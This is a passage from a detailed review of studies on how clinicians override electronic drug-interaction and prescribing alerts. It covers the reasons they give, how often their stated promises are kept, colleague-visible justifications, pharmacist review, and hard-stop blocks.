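| Will monitor or take precautions | 44% | 33% | 40% |
| Dose adjusted, or will adjust it | 17% | 27% | 5% |
| Patient has tolerated the drugs before | 16% | 26% | 6% |
| Alert not clinically significant | Not on the list | None recorded | 20% |
| Benefit outweighs risk, or no good alternative | Under 1% | Under 1% | 18% |
| No reason, or "other" without an explanation | 16% | 13% | Not included |

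At the ten American sites, a fifth of the recorded reasons were that the alert was unimportant or wrong. The list at Partners, in Boston, had no such option. A doctor there who thought an alert was trivial could choose "other" and type an explanation, choose "other" and leave the box empty, or select a promise to monitor the patient. The last two were quicker, so some doctors may have selected the promise when they actually disagreed with the alert.

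The order of the options may matter too. In the last three months of 2024, 73 pharmacists at nine outpatient pharmacies in one American health system overrode 93,010 alerts. They had four buttons and could add a comment. They chose the first button, "Clinician Reviewed", for 89.4 percent of the overrides. Habit may explain this, but the phrase is also vague enough to be true of almost any override, so it doesn't show whether the pharmacist read the patient's record, phoned the prescriber or just glanced at the screen.

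The pharmacists rarely added anything more specific, even for the most dangerous combinations. They overrode 6,923 interaction alerts for severe or contraindicated pairs and commented on only 78, about 1 percent. Requiring a comment for these alerts might produce better explanations, but the Veterans Affairs centres had a similar requirement and more than half of the answers there were blank.

### Whether the reasons were true

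Slight and colleagues checked the reasons prescribers gave for overrides at the Boston practices against patients' charts. The prescribers overrode 60.2 percent of 24,849 alerts, even though Partners had pruned its rules to limit false alarms.

Among prescribers who had received at least 20 alerts, the researchers picked the 62 with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides at random from each, for a total of 496. A doctor and a pharmacist screened out drug combinations that were too dangerous to justify, such as pairs that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. They judged the remaining 338 overrides (68.2 percent) appropriate.

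A pharmacist then searched the charts of those 338 cases for evidence that the prescriber had acted on the stated reason, or that the reason was correct. The table gives the results for the four most common reasons.

| Reason | Cases checked | Evidence the pharmacist looked for | Cases with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | A test ordered within a set period | 43 (35.5%) |
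| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | The recommended dose change, or monitoring if the alert specified no dose | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Enough time on the newer drug | 63 (80.8%) |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | A possible explanation in the notes | 70 (87.5%) |

Prescribers who promised to monitor the patient did so in only about a third of cases. This is a serious failure because the override was often acceptable only with monitoring, as when Bactrim is prescribed with warfarin.

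Overrides marked "other" without an explanation were better supported than the promises. The notes contained a possible reason for 70 of these 80 overrides, and in 47 of them the patient had previously been on both drugs. The comparison is not quite fair, since a possible explanation is much easier to find than a test ordered on time. But it does show that whether someone filled in the box is poor evidence of whether the decision was good.

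The few prescribers who typed an explanation usually wrote something informative. Of these 18, six wrote that another clinician had recommended the drug, three wrote that they had told the patient not to take the two drugs together, and two wrote that they were gradually reducing the dose of one of the drugs.

The choice of reason may also have affected which overrides counted as appropriate. The published counts imply that every override marked "already tolerated" or "other" passed the initial screening, including the 80 with no explanation, but the reviewers rejected 97 of the 218 marked "will monitor". Under a stricter standard, which would require an override to pass the screening and have a reason supported by the chart, only 214 of the 496 overrides (43 percent) would count as appropriate.

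#### How far the Boston result applies elsewhere

The study deliberately sampled 62 prescribers who overrode alerts more often than their colleagues. They may also have been more careless about their promises, so the average prescriber at Partners might have kept more than 35.5 percent of them. The number of cases is also small, so chance alone could move the figure by eight or nine percentage points in either direction.

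The chart review could be wrong in either direction. Some patients may have had tests outside the Partners network that never appeared in their records, which would make the prescribers look worse than they were. Some time limits were generous, which could make them look better. For example, a lithium test counted if the doctor ordered it within 12 weeks, by which time the patient might already have come to harm.

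The chart supported the stated reason least often for staff physicians, in 67 of their 143 appropriate overrides (47 percent), compared with 49 of 59 for nurses (83 percent) and 33 of 34 for medical assistants (97 percent). The groups may have handled different kinds of orders, so the gap may not mean that physicians were less conscientious. For example, a nurse who mostly renews old prescriptions can truthfully say that the patient has tolerated both drugs.

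Alanazi and colleagues conclude from the override reasons that physicians in Medina were ready to deal with the consequences of around 58 percent of alerts, but they did not check the physicians' promises against charts. Hospital inpatients usually have more blood tests than people at home, so the Medina physicians may have kept more of their promises than the Boston prescribers, but the study has no data on this.

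#### False statements and forgotten promises

"Patient has already tolerated combination" describes the past, so it is already true or false when the doctor selects it. The Boston researchers accepted this reason if five half-lives of the newer drug had passed, enough time for a regularly taken drug to nearly reach its steady level in the body. In 15 of the 78 cases, the chart did not show that this much time had passed. Slight and colleagues suspect that some prescribers picked a reason at random to get past the alert.

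"Will monitor as recommended" is a promise, and the log entry is the same whether or not the doctor means it or keeps it. Suppose three doctors choose this reason when they override the warfarin alert. One orders the INR test that afternoon. Another means to order it but is called away to an emergency and forgets. The third never intended to order it and clicked the top option to save time.

A reminder a few days later would help the doctor who forgot to order the test, but probably not the one who never meant to. The chart can show that neither patient had the test, but usually not what the doctor intended. Similarly, if a police supervisor overrode an AI agent's legal warning by promising to get a warrant, the log usually wouldn't show whether the supervisor meant to get one.

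Doctors break some of the promises they make in override reasons partly because of how the software works. Wright and colleagues found that only one of the ten sites let prescribers order a precaution directly from the alert, and only for a few interactions. At the other sites, a doctor who clicked "will monitor" had to order the test separately. Some systems also did not let doctors stop the patient's existing drug from the alert, so a doctor who agreed with the warning and wanted to keep the new drug had to override the alert, state that she would stop the old drug, and then remember to do so.

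Wright and colleagues therefore recommend that prescribers be able to order tests, change doses and stop drugs from the alert itself. This would save time and should prevent some lapses, but it may not be enough, because the Partners software already offered follow-up tests on the alert screen and prescribers there still kept only about a third of their promises to monitor. A hospital could also order the test automatically unless the doctor cancels it, or check the log against laboratory orders and contact prescribers whose promised tests are missing.

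Clinicians at the ten sites also gave reasons that passed the decision to somebody else, such as "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician", even when they had placed the order themselves. The software did not necessarily notify the pharmacist or physician, so each person could assume the other was dealing with the risk. Wright and colleagues suggest requiring the prescriber to name the responsible person, who would then have to approve the order.

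### How reasons can expose faulty rules

Override reasons can still help the people who maintain the alerts, even if many individual answers are unreliable. If prescribers keep objecting to the same rule, the hospital can have someone examine it.

*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* tests this idea in six intensive care units between June and November 2016. Clinicians could override an alert without giving a reason or choose from up to six reasons, including "Inaccurate warning". They chose that reason for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Reviewers examined the 93 that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions and agreed with the clinicians in 61 cases (66 percent).

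Some of the allergy alerts were obviously wrong. One patient's record listed an allergy to heparin, an anticoagulant, and counted the salt water it came in as an ingredient, so the software warned against potassium chloride, which also came in salt water. Another patient had reacted badly to seafood. Somebody had recorded this as an iodine allergy, so the software warned against amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. Several dose alerts were also wrong because the software didn't account for dialysis.

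Clinicians were right about 40 of the 48 allergy alerts they called inaccurate, but staff changed only one of the allergy records during the patient's stay in intensive care. The hospital did not yet routinely use the override reasons to improve its alerts.

The reviewers may have rejected all 15 interaction overrides partly because their standard was strict. They counted an alert as accurate if the combination put the patient at any risk, however rare the harm. Most of the 15 involved drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the clinicians may have meant that the risk was acceptable because intensive care staff were already monitoring the patient's heart. If so, "Will monitor" was a better option on the menu, and a hospital that took "Inaccurate warning" literally might have switched off a valid alert.

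*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* combines override data with a survey of prescribers. It examines alerts for very severe interactions, of which prescribers initially accepted only 11.8 percent. Two kinds of alert had override rates above 90 percent, and each had a specific flaw:

- The software warned about two anticoagulants if a doctor had prescribed both within 14 days, even if the patient never took them at the same time. The rule needed a time window suited to those drugs.
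- The software warned about two drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm without checking whether the patient had a recent normal heart tracing. The rule needed to include that result.

In the survey, prescribers said they overrode an alert when it was not clinically relevant, when it no longer applied, or when they had already arranged monitoring. These answers matched the pattern in the override data, so the hospital could learn what was wrong with the alerts by asking prescribers occasionally, without making them justify every override.

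Optional reasons may also be more informative than compulsory ones. Only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts in the six intensive care units ever chose "Inaccurate warning", and the person who used it most did so for 39 percent of their overrides. The researchers take this as a sign that clinicians chose the reason deliberately. Requiring a reason every time would have produced far more answers, but many would probably have come from people who just wanted to finish the order.

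## Overrides that someone else reads

Most override reasons go into a log that nobody checks, so a doctor who enters a careless or false one rarely faces consequences. If colleagues can see the reason in the patient's chart, she may worry about what they will think and drop a doubtful order. A hospital can also regularly compare her override record with her colleagues', which can put pressure on her general habits whether or not she gives reasons. It can also have a pharmacist read her overrides and contact her about the dangerous ones, which can protect the patient even if she didn't think about who would read them.

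Researchers have tested visible reasons and peer comparison mainly on antibiotics. The evidence on pharmacist review comes from drug interactions.

### The antibiotic trial

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, flu and bronchitis, although viruses cause most of these infections. Reteaching the guidelines has achieved little, probably because many doctors already know them.

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested whether social pressure would work better. They randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, some or all of these interventions for 18 months:

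- *Accountable justification* asked clinicians who ordered an antibiotic to write a reason where colleagues could read it.
- *Peer comparison* emailed clinicians their rate of unnecessary antibiotic prescribing alongside that of the lowest prescribers.
- *Suggested alternatives* offered clinicians a list of other treatments, with no social pressure.

The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), describes the justification step. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis such as acute bronchitis, an alert summarised the guideline against prescribing one. To continue, she ticked a box and typed a reason in her own words, with no menu to choose from. The alert included a notice that other clinicians could see this text in the patient's record.

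If she typed nothing, the record instead showed the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the antibiotic, the record showed neither a reason nor that sentence. At the Veterans Affairs centres, leaving the box empty was an easy way past an alert, but in the antibiotic trial it was probably the most embarrassing choice.

Persell and colleagues expected the alert to work partly through fear of colleagues' judgment, but also by reminding clinicians of the professional standard and by making it more work to prescribe an antibiotic than not to. The trial can't separate these effects. It didn't assign anyone to read the notes, so any social pressure came from the possibility that a colleague might read them.

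For the peer-comparison emails, the researchers calculated each clinician's rate of unnecessary prescribing from recent visits every month or two. The best 10 percent in each region received an email with the subject line "You are a top performer." Everyone else received the message "You are not a top performer. You are prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics." The researchers avoided comparisons with the average because these can lead people who are already better than average to slip back.

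The next table shows the share of visits at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic for a diagnosis that did not call for one. The adjusted difference is how much further that share fell than in the control practices, after accounting for earlier trends and any other interventions a practice received. The last column comes from a follow-up by Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*.

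| Group | Start of trial | Month 18 | Adjusted difference in points (95% CI) | One year after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – | 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) | 6.3% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) | 8.8% |

A research brief from the USC Schaeffer Center (2016), where some of the researchers worked, credits accountable justification with a 77 percent reduction in inappropriate prescribing. That figure is misleading because inappropriate prescribing also fell by 46 percent in the control group. About three-fifths of the fall in the justification group would probably have happened without the alert.

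The remaining effect is large. If the justification group had improved only as much as the controls, its rate would have ended at about 12 percent instead of 5.2 percent. That 7-point difference means one fewer unnecessary antibiotic for every 14 such visits.

Suggested alternatives had almost the same estimated effect as peer comparison, which makes it harder to attribute the trial's results to social pressure. However, the confidence interval for suggested alternatives just included zero, and the trend did not differ significantly from that of the controls (P = 0.66). The trial therefore shows that accountable justification and peer comparison worked better than education alone, but not that they worked better than a prompt without an audience.

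### Why did the control group improve?

Clinicians may prescribe more carefully when they know that researchers are watching. The clearest sign comes from a pilot of the same interventions at one Chicago clinic (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*). Among the 28 participating clinicians, unnecessary prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent in a year. Having to write a visible reason made no detectable difference (odds ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29). The estimate for peer comparison was more promising, at 0.45, but could also be due to chance (0.18 to 1.11).

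Prescribing changed much less among ten doctors at the clinic who did not take part, from 35.3 to 28.6 percent. The participants had taken a short course on the guidelines, knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions and received up to $300 a month. Any of these could have changed their behaviour, and doctors who volunteer for such a study may also be more willing to change.

The pilot is weak evidence against making reasons visible. Only four clinicians received no intervention, and once the overall rate had fallen to about 5 percent, no intervention could lower it much further. Persell and colleagues could not rule out effects large enough to matter.

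The researchers checked whether clinicians were avoiding the alert by recording a different diagnosis, such as sinusitis, for which an antibiotic may be appropriate, and found no sign of this. They also looked for patients who had gone without an antibiotic they needed, since social pressure can discourage good prescriptions too. In eight cases an antibiotic might have helped, but none of these patients died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups.

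### After the interventions stopped

After the main trial, the researchers switched off the alerts, stopped the emails and followed prescribing for another year. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, gives the rates at the start and end of that year. Unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent in the justification group and from 4.8 to 6.3 percent in the peer-comparison group. In the control group it fell from 14.2 to 11.8 percent.

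By the end of the year, only the peer-comparison group was still significantly better than the controls. The justification group's lead had shrunk from 8.1 points to 1.6. This suggests that clinicians did not form a lasting habit from having to write reasons for 18 months, and that a hospital would have to keep the alert running to keep the benefit.

Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the alerts disappeared, whereas a missing email is easier to overlook. The emails may also have led clinicians to think of careful prescribing as part of being a good doctor. Both explanations are plausible, but the follow-up tested neither. In an article from the USC Price School, Linder says it may make sense for clinics to keep the interventions permanently because they are cheap.

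The follow-up also helps explain why the control group improved during the trial. Its prescribing rate kept falling after the trial ended, which fits a general decline in antibiotic prescribing better than a temporary effect of being watched. We would expect some of that effect to disappear once the trial was over.

### Later trials

Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022) ran the closest later test, on opioid prescribing for new pain in patients who had not taken opioids in the past year. In *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing*, they randomly assigned 48 practices in three American health systems to receive a visible-reason requirement, peer-comparison emails, both or neither. Every practice also received an alert with a guideline.

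The visible-reason requirement had no clear effect (adjusted odds ratio 0.74, confidence interval 0.46 to 1.18). This may be because the health systems' computing committees had asked the researchers not to put a "no justification" sentence in the record, so a clinician who left the box empty faced no obvious embarrassment. The trial could also have missed a real effect, because the researchers had planned for about 20 percent of patients to receive an opioid and only 3.1 percent did.

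Kraemer and colleagues' results give little reason to think that the peer comparison emails changed prescribing. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.60 (0.38 to 0.96) suggests an effect, but the emails did not begin until several months into the trial, and the estimated odds ratio was already 0.60 before anyone received one and 0.59 afterwards. The practices assigned to peer comparison probably prescribed fewer opioids from the start, and the researchers lacked usable data from the previous year to adjust for this. They still conclude that the emails have the potential to reduce harm.

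Across all four groups, when an alert showed clinicians the guideline after they ordered an opioid, they went ahead with the order 88 percent of the time, close to the override rates for drug-interaction alerts.

Other evidence on peer comparison is more favourable. A review, *Antimicrobial tele-stewardship strategies and their application to the rural outpatient setting*, describes a 2020 study by Cummings and colleagues at three busy rural urgent care clinics. Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing fell by 14.9 percentage points after a programme in which peer comparison was a major component, though the other components may have contributed.

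A trial now under way includes a true drug interaction, between opioids and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), which are more likely to cause an overdose when patients take them together. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for the trial, which covers 181 primary care practices. In one group, clinicians who prescribe both to a patient at high risk of overdose see a request to write a reason in the medical record. The researchers expect results by mid-2027.

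Even a good result would not show that making the reason visible worked, because the same clinicians also see a warning about the patient's risk and a prompt to prescribe naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. The main outcome also combines three prescribing practices. Gellad and colleagues let clinicians dismiss the request without writing anything. They assumed that 94 percent of patients under usual care would not be taking both drugs, so there is little room for improvement on the interaction itself.

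### Would the same pressure work on interaction alerts?

Social pressure works unusually well against prescribing antibiotics for colds because guidelines advise against them for nearly every patient in the trial. A clinician who has to explain such a prescription to her colleagues is usually defending a mistake. Overrides of interaction alerts, however, are often correct. A doctor with a good reason can write it down and proceed, so making reasons visible to colleagues should have a smaller effect on the total number of overrides. It could still prevent bad overrides, but some doctors might cancel useful drugs to avoid writing an explanation.

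Peer comparison would need more changes. In the antibiotic trial, a clinician's prescribing rate roughly measured her mistakes. An override rate also includes correct overrides, so a doctor could lower her rate and become a "top performer" by cancelling sound orders. A hospital would have to compare doctors only by their inappropriate overrides, and experts would have to review charts to identify those.

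How often alerts appear also matters. Clinicians in the trial each had fewer than four visits a month for infections that did not call for antibiotics (16,959 visits in total), and they saw the alert only if they tried to prescribe an antibiotic. The New York clinicians in Ancker's study each received about 69 drug alerts a month. Colleagues would be unlikely to read that many explanations, and doctors would probably notice and start pasting in the same phrase every time.

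Having someone else read the reason for an override is therefore most promising for a small number of alerts that are nearly always right. An AI agent's legal warnings would qualify only if the agent rarely warned by mistake.

### Pharmacists who review overrides

At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, a prescriber who overrides an alert for a very severe drug interaction must type an explanation and confirm it with a password. Clinical pharmacists check the overrides and read the explanations every day except Sunday. If an override looks dangerous, the pharmacist writes a recommendation in the patient's record, and also phones the doctor if the risk could be severe.

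*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers this arrangement from January 2019 to January 2021. The software produced 38,409 very severe alerts, and prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of them. The pharmacists reviewed only 14,320 overrides, partly because once the system had shown them an interaction, it did not show them the same one for the same patient again for 14 days. They made a recommendation in 453 cases (3.2 percent), and doctors accepted 79.2 percent of the recommendations.

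The override rate was high even though a pharmacist would read the explanations. The study had no comparison group, so the rate might have been even higher without the reviews. But the pharmacists let 96.8 percent of the overrides stand, which suggests that most overrides did not need deterring.

More than 3.2 percent of the original decisions may have been mistakes. A doctor might override an alert and then stop one of the drugs or order an ECG before the pharmacist looked at the case. The researchers cite three other studies in which reviewers judged between 45 and 82 percent of overrides appropriate, well below the 96.8 percent in Leuven. A pharmacist deciding whether to contact a busy doctor may also use a higher threshold than a researcher grading old charts.

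#### False reasons that the pharmacists caught

More than half of the reviewed overrides concerned two anticoagulants. Doctors usually explained that the patient was switching from one to the other and would not take both at once. In 88 of 8,159 cases, the pharmacists found that the patient was prescribed both at the same time, which carries a high risk of major bleeding. Doctors accepted the pharmacists' recommendations in all 88 cases.

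The false explanations in the log looked the same as the thousands of true ones, so only a reader who compared them with the patient's current prescriptions could tell them apart. The researchers blame alert fatigue, since doctors had typed the same explanation for so many false alarms. The doctors' immediate agreement also suggests that they had made a mistake rather than deliberately accepted the risk.

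#### The cost per corrected order

Doctors accepted about 359 recommendations, so the pharmacists reviewed about 40 overrides for each order they corrected. That ratio varied greatly with the drugs involved.

| Drug combination | Overrides reviewed | Recommendations | Accepted | Reviews per corrected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two anticoagulants | 8,159 | 88 | 100% | 93 |
| Flecainide or sotalol with another drug that can disturb heart rhythm | 2,283 | 72 | 80.4% | 39 |
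| Certain statins and macrolide antibiotics | 477 | 60 | 63.5% | 13 |
| Valproic acid and a carbapenem antibiotic | 63 | 10 | 80% | 8 |

The anticoagulant alerts required the most reviews because the software could not recognise a properly timed switch. If it had alerted only for the 88 real overlaps, the pharmacists would have had about 6,250 overrides to review, or about 17 for each corrected order, instead of 14,320. Better rules would therefore save time for both pharmacists and doctors.

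The hospital does not report the cost of these reviews, but its staffing gives an upper limit. The whole medication-checking service used half of a full-time post, or one full-time year over the two-year study. If a full-time year is 1,700 hours, the pharmacists spent at most 7 minutes per override and 4.7 hours per corrected order. At an illustrative wage of $80 an hour, each corrected order cost at most $380. The true cost was lower because the service also checked prescriptions for many other problems.

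At the rates in the national model by Slight and colleagues, 359 uncorrected orders would lead to about 13 adverse drug events, which would cost at least about $57,000 to treat. The whole service would cost $136,000 at the illustrative wage, so the reviews would pay for themselves if they took less than about 40 percent of the pharmacists' time.

This estimate assumes that correcting the order prevents all of those events, which is too optimistic. But very severe interactions may cause more harm than the average inappropriate override, and the estimate leaves out the patient's suffering. Pharmacist review looks affordable, especially for drug combinations where one in every 8 to 13 reviews leads to a correction.

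Reviewing an override afterward works in medicine because many drug interactions, such as warfarin with Bactrim, take days to cause harm. A pharmacist who phones the next morning can still protect the patient. But if a police supervisor overrode an AI agent's warning about an illegal phone search, the agent could finish the search in minutes, before anyone reviewed the override. Preventing the search would require a second person's consent before it began.

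## Making an override harder

A hospital can require a second person's consent before a dangerous order goes ahead, but it also has simpler ways to slow a prescriber down. From least to most burdensome, they are an extra click, a password, a call to somebody else and an absolute block. A more burdensome obstacle should deter more careless overrides, but it will also hold up more correct orders and give people more reason to look for a way around it.

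### An extra click or a short pause

Researchers have tested the simplest obstacles mainly on wrong-patient orders, which doctors enter in one patient's record when they mean another's. NEJM Journal Watch describes a four-month study at five emergency departments in New York City, where doctors had to wait 2.5 seconds and then confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 percent, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders.

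The pause added only about three seconds per order, or 2.1 minutes per shift. It prevented about one error per 1,700 orders, so preventing each error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time.

Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a randomised trial in which some clinicians confirmed the patient's name, gender and age with a single click, while others had to retype the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. AHRQ PSNet's *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* reports that retyping significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. According to MDedge, retyping added 6.6 seconds to each ordering session in that trial. In another study, it added 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who were used to it.

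A brief pause works well against orders for the wrong patient, because a doctor who notices the wrong name on the screen immediately recognizes her mistake. A doctor who overrides an interaction alert usually means to prescribe the drug, so an extra click only confirms her intention. This may be why requiring a response made no detectable difference in Strom's trial of alerts about prescribing warfarin with NSAIDs.

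### A password from the pharmacist

A password may not deter many overrides if it is easy to enter. Prescribers in Leuven had to enter one to override an alert, and they still overrode most of their alerts.

At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a doctor who wanted to override an alert about a contraindicated drug pair had to contact a hospital pharmacist for a random password that changed every day, then enter it and select a reason. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examined these alerts from December 2011 to November 2012. Doctors overrode 111 of 170 alerts (65.3 percent) and cancelled the order after the other 59.

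The log originally contained 1,449 alerts, but many were repeats. Some doctors clicked "cancel" to dismiss the warning, found they had cancelled the order, and entered it again. Others cancelled on purpose, then reconsidered, reordered the same drugs and asked for a password. The researchers merged repeated alerts for the same doctor, patient and drug pair. Otherwise, they would have counted many orders as cancelled that later went ahead.

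Alert fatigue probably doesn't explain these overrides. Even counting the repeats, the hospital's 550 or so doctors received fewer than three of these alerts each in a year. Nasuhara and colleagues argue that the doctors who overrode the alerts must have known about the danger, because they had to contact a pharmacist first.

The researchers found no recorded harm from the interactions up to 28 months later, but 111 overrides are too few to rule out a modest risk. If about 2.7 percent of such overrides led to harm, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 111.

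Doctors were much more willing to give up some combinations than others, as the next table shows for four pairs.

| Drug pair | Overridden | Cancelled | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statin and fibrate, which both lower blood fats | 35 | 8 | 81% |
| Two triptans, which treat migraine | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Potassium-sparing diuretic with another one or with potassium chloride | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Albumin tannate, for diarrhoea, and iron | 7 | 10 | 41% |

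Doctors most readily gave up combining albumin tannate with iron, a pair that Nasuhara and colleagues describe as low-risk. The numbers are small, but they suggest that when overriding was harder, doctors decided whether to persist partly by how much they wanted the drug rather than by how dangerous the combination was.

Japanese drug labels distinguish between relative contraindications, which doctors should avoid, and outright ones, which the label prohibits. The hospital required a password for both, and the study pooled them, so we can't tell from it whether doctors overrode the outright ones less often, as we might expect.

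The study also can't show why the 59 cancellations happened. The system recorded each password but not the conversations with pharmacists, so a doctor who took a pharmacist's advice looks the same in the data as one who cancelled to avoid calling. Nearly all the logged reasons were "others". The study also had no comparison group with an ordinary soft stop.

### Strom's nearly hard stop

The best test of making an alert harder to override is a trial by Strom's group involving orders for warfarin and Bactrim together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians, and included 1,971 in the analysis. In the control group, pharmacists followed their usual practice of phoning clinicians who ordered both drugs.

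In the other group, the software blocked the order. The message on the screen described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. What the clinician had to do next depended on the order:

- If she was ordering warfarin for a patient already taking the antibiotic, she had to stop the antibiotic, and the warfarin order would then go through.
- If she was ordering the antibiotic and thought the need was urgent, she had to phone the pharmacy.

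A clinician could also get past the block without a call by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians did this only seven times, possibly because the message did not mention the option.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not, within ten minutes, reorder the drug that had triggered the alert. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57.2 percent) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5 percent). After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88 percent lower with the block (odds ratio 0.12, confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). Even the upper end of that interval would be a large reduction, of 67 percent.

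However, the 194 alerts involved only 55 clinicians and 52 patients, which helps explain the wide interval. The effect also faded after the first three months, when clinicians gave the desired response less often, although the two groups still differed at the end.

#### The orders that clinicians entered again

Clinicians re-entered the drug after 83 of the 194 blocked orders, or 43 percent, but some of them may have been complying with the block. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 re-entered orders were for warfarin. A clinician who stopped the antibiotic and then ordered warfarin again was doing what the message had told her to do, but the researchers would have counted her response as undesired if she reordered it within ten minutes.

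We can't tell how many of the 78 were like this. The high share of warfarin is not by itself evidence of compliance, because warfarin also accounted for 121 of the 128 reorders in the control group, whose clinicians never saw the message.

The ten-minute limit could also make the block look better than it was. A clinician who phoned the pharmacy and reordered the antibiotic after 15 minutes would count as a success, as would one who gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed.

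#### Four delayed treatments

The trial began on 9 August 2006 and was supposed to last seven months. The hospital's ethics board at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because it was sure the block would work and worried about the patients whose doctors would not get it. The board approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for problems every month.

Those checks found four patients in the blocked group whose treatment had gone wrong:

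- One waited three days for the antibiotic.
- One, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- One waited three days for warfarin.
- One waited a day for warfarin.

The board ended the trial on 13 February 2007, about a month early. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), the hospitals then abandoned the block.

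Accounts differ on whether the delays injured anyone. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people", and he told HealthExec that it had caused harm. But Penn Medicine, which ran the hospitals, says that none of the four patients was harmed. Strom and Schinnar's own account supports this, since the researchers reviewed the patients' records and found no infection or clotting problem that the delays could have caused. The most accurate description is that the block put four patients at serious risk but caused no detected injury.

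The risk was probably greater for the patients who needed the antibiotic. In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital noted that it is the best drug for some serious infections. He judged going without it more dangerous for these patients than its interaction with warfarin, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

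As Strom and Schinnar note, the trial can't show whether the block did more good than harm, because the researchers did not check how many bleeds it had prevented.

Strom thought the delays were probably due to clinicians getting distracted before they phoned the pharmacy, and that a simpler procedure might reduce them. For example, a hospital could send blocked orders straight to a pharmacist, who would call the prescriber. This is close to the usual practice in Philadelphia, where a pharmacist phones any prescriber who orders both drugs. Around 300 patients a year there still received both, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

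### Blocking tests

Blocks on laboratory tests have caused fewer problems, probably because a short delay to a test usually matters less than a delay to treatment. *Reducing Duplicate Testing* (Tuttle, Stagno and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways to stop doctors from ordering the same test twice. One required the doctor to phone the laboratory and justify the repeat. The other, called a "Smart Alert", let the doctor bypass the warning without calling.

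In *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests*, Maguire quotes Gary Procop, one of the researchers, as saying the softer alerts were "nowhere near as effective". They still cut duplicate orders by slightly more than half. IVTeam summarises an earlier paper by Procop's group, in which a block stopped 11,790 duplicate orders in two years and saved $183,586, about $16 per order. The researchers looked for reports of harm to patients and found none.

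More recent studies also found large effects. Medical Xpress (2019) describes a hard stop on a panel of stool tests for gut infections. The share of inappropriate orders fell from 21.5 percent before the stop to 4.9 percent afterwards. The stop and a separate alert together reduced testing by 46 percent. That is about twice the original share of inappropriate orders, so doctors may also have stopped ordering some appropriate tests or replaced them with other tests. The estimated saving of $168,000 allows for the cost of alternatives.

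ACP Gastroenterology's *Computerized clinical decision support may help reduce unnecessary C. diff testing* (2022) reports a two-year study of 15 American hospitals that used hard or soft stops for tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. The stops appeared if the patient had already been tested or had recently taken laxatives, which can also cause diarrhoea. Testing fell, but the hospitals were not randomly assigned to use the stops, so other changes may have contributed.

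Some hospitals take the strictest approach and remove an option completely. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* includes three studies of this approach, and in all three, doctors ordered fewer tests and spending fell.

An absolute limit doesn't always help, though. In a 2019 randomised trial, Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues allowed some clinicians to open only one patient's record at a time and others to open up to four. The 3,356 clinicians placed orders in about 4.5 million sessions. The rate of wrong-patient orders was 90.7 per 100,000 sessions with the limit and 88.0 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The limit could not affect sessions in which the clinician would have opened only one record anyway.

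### Hard stops across 32 studies

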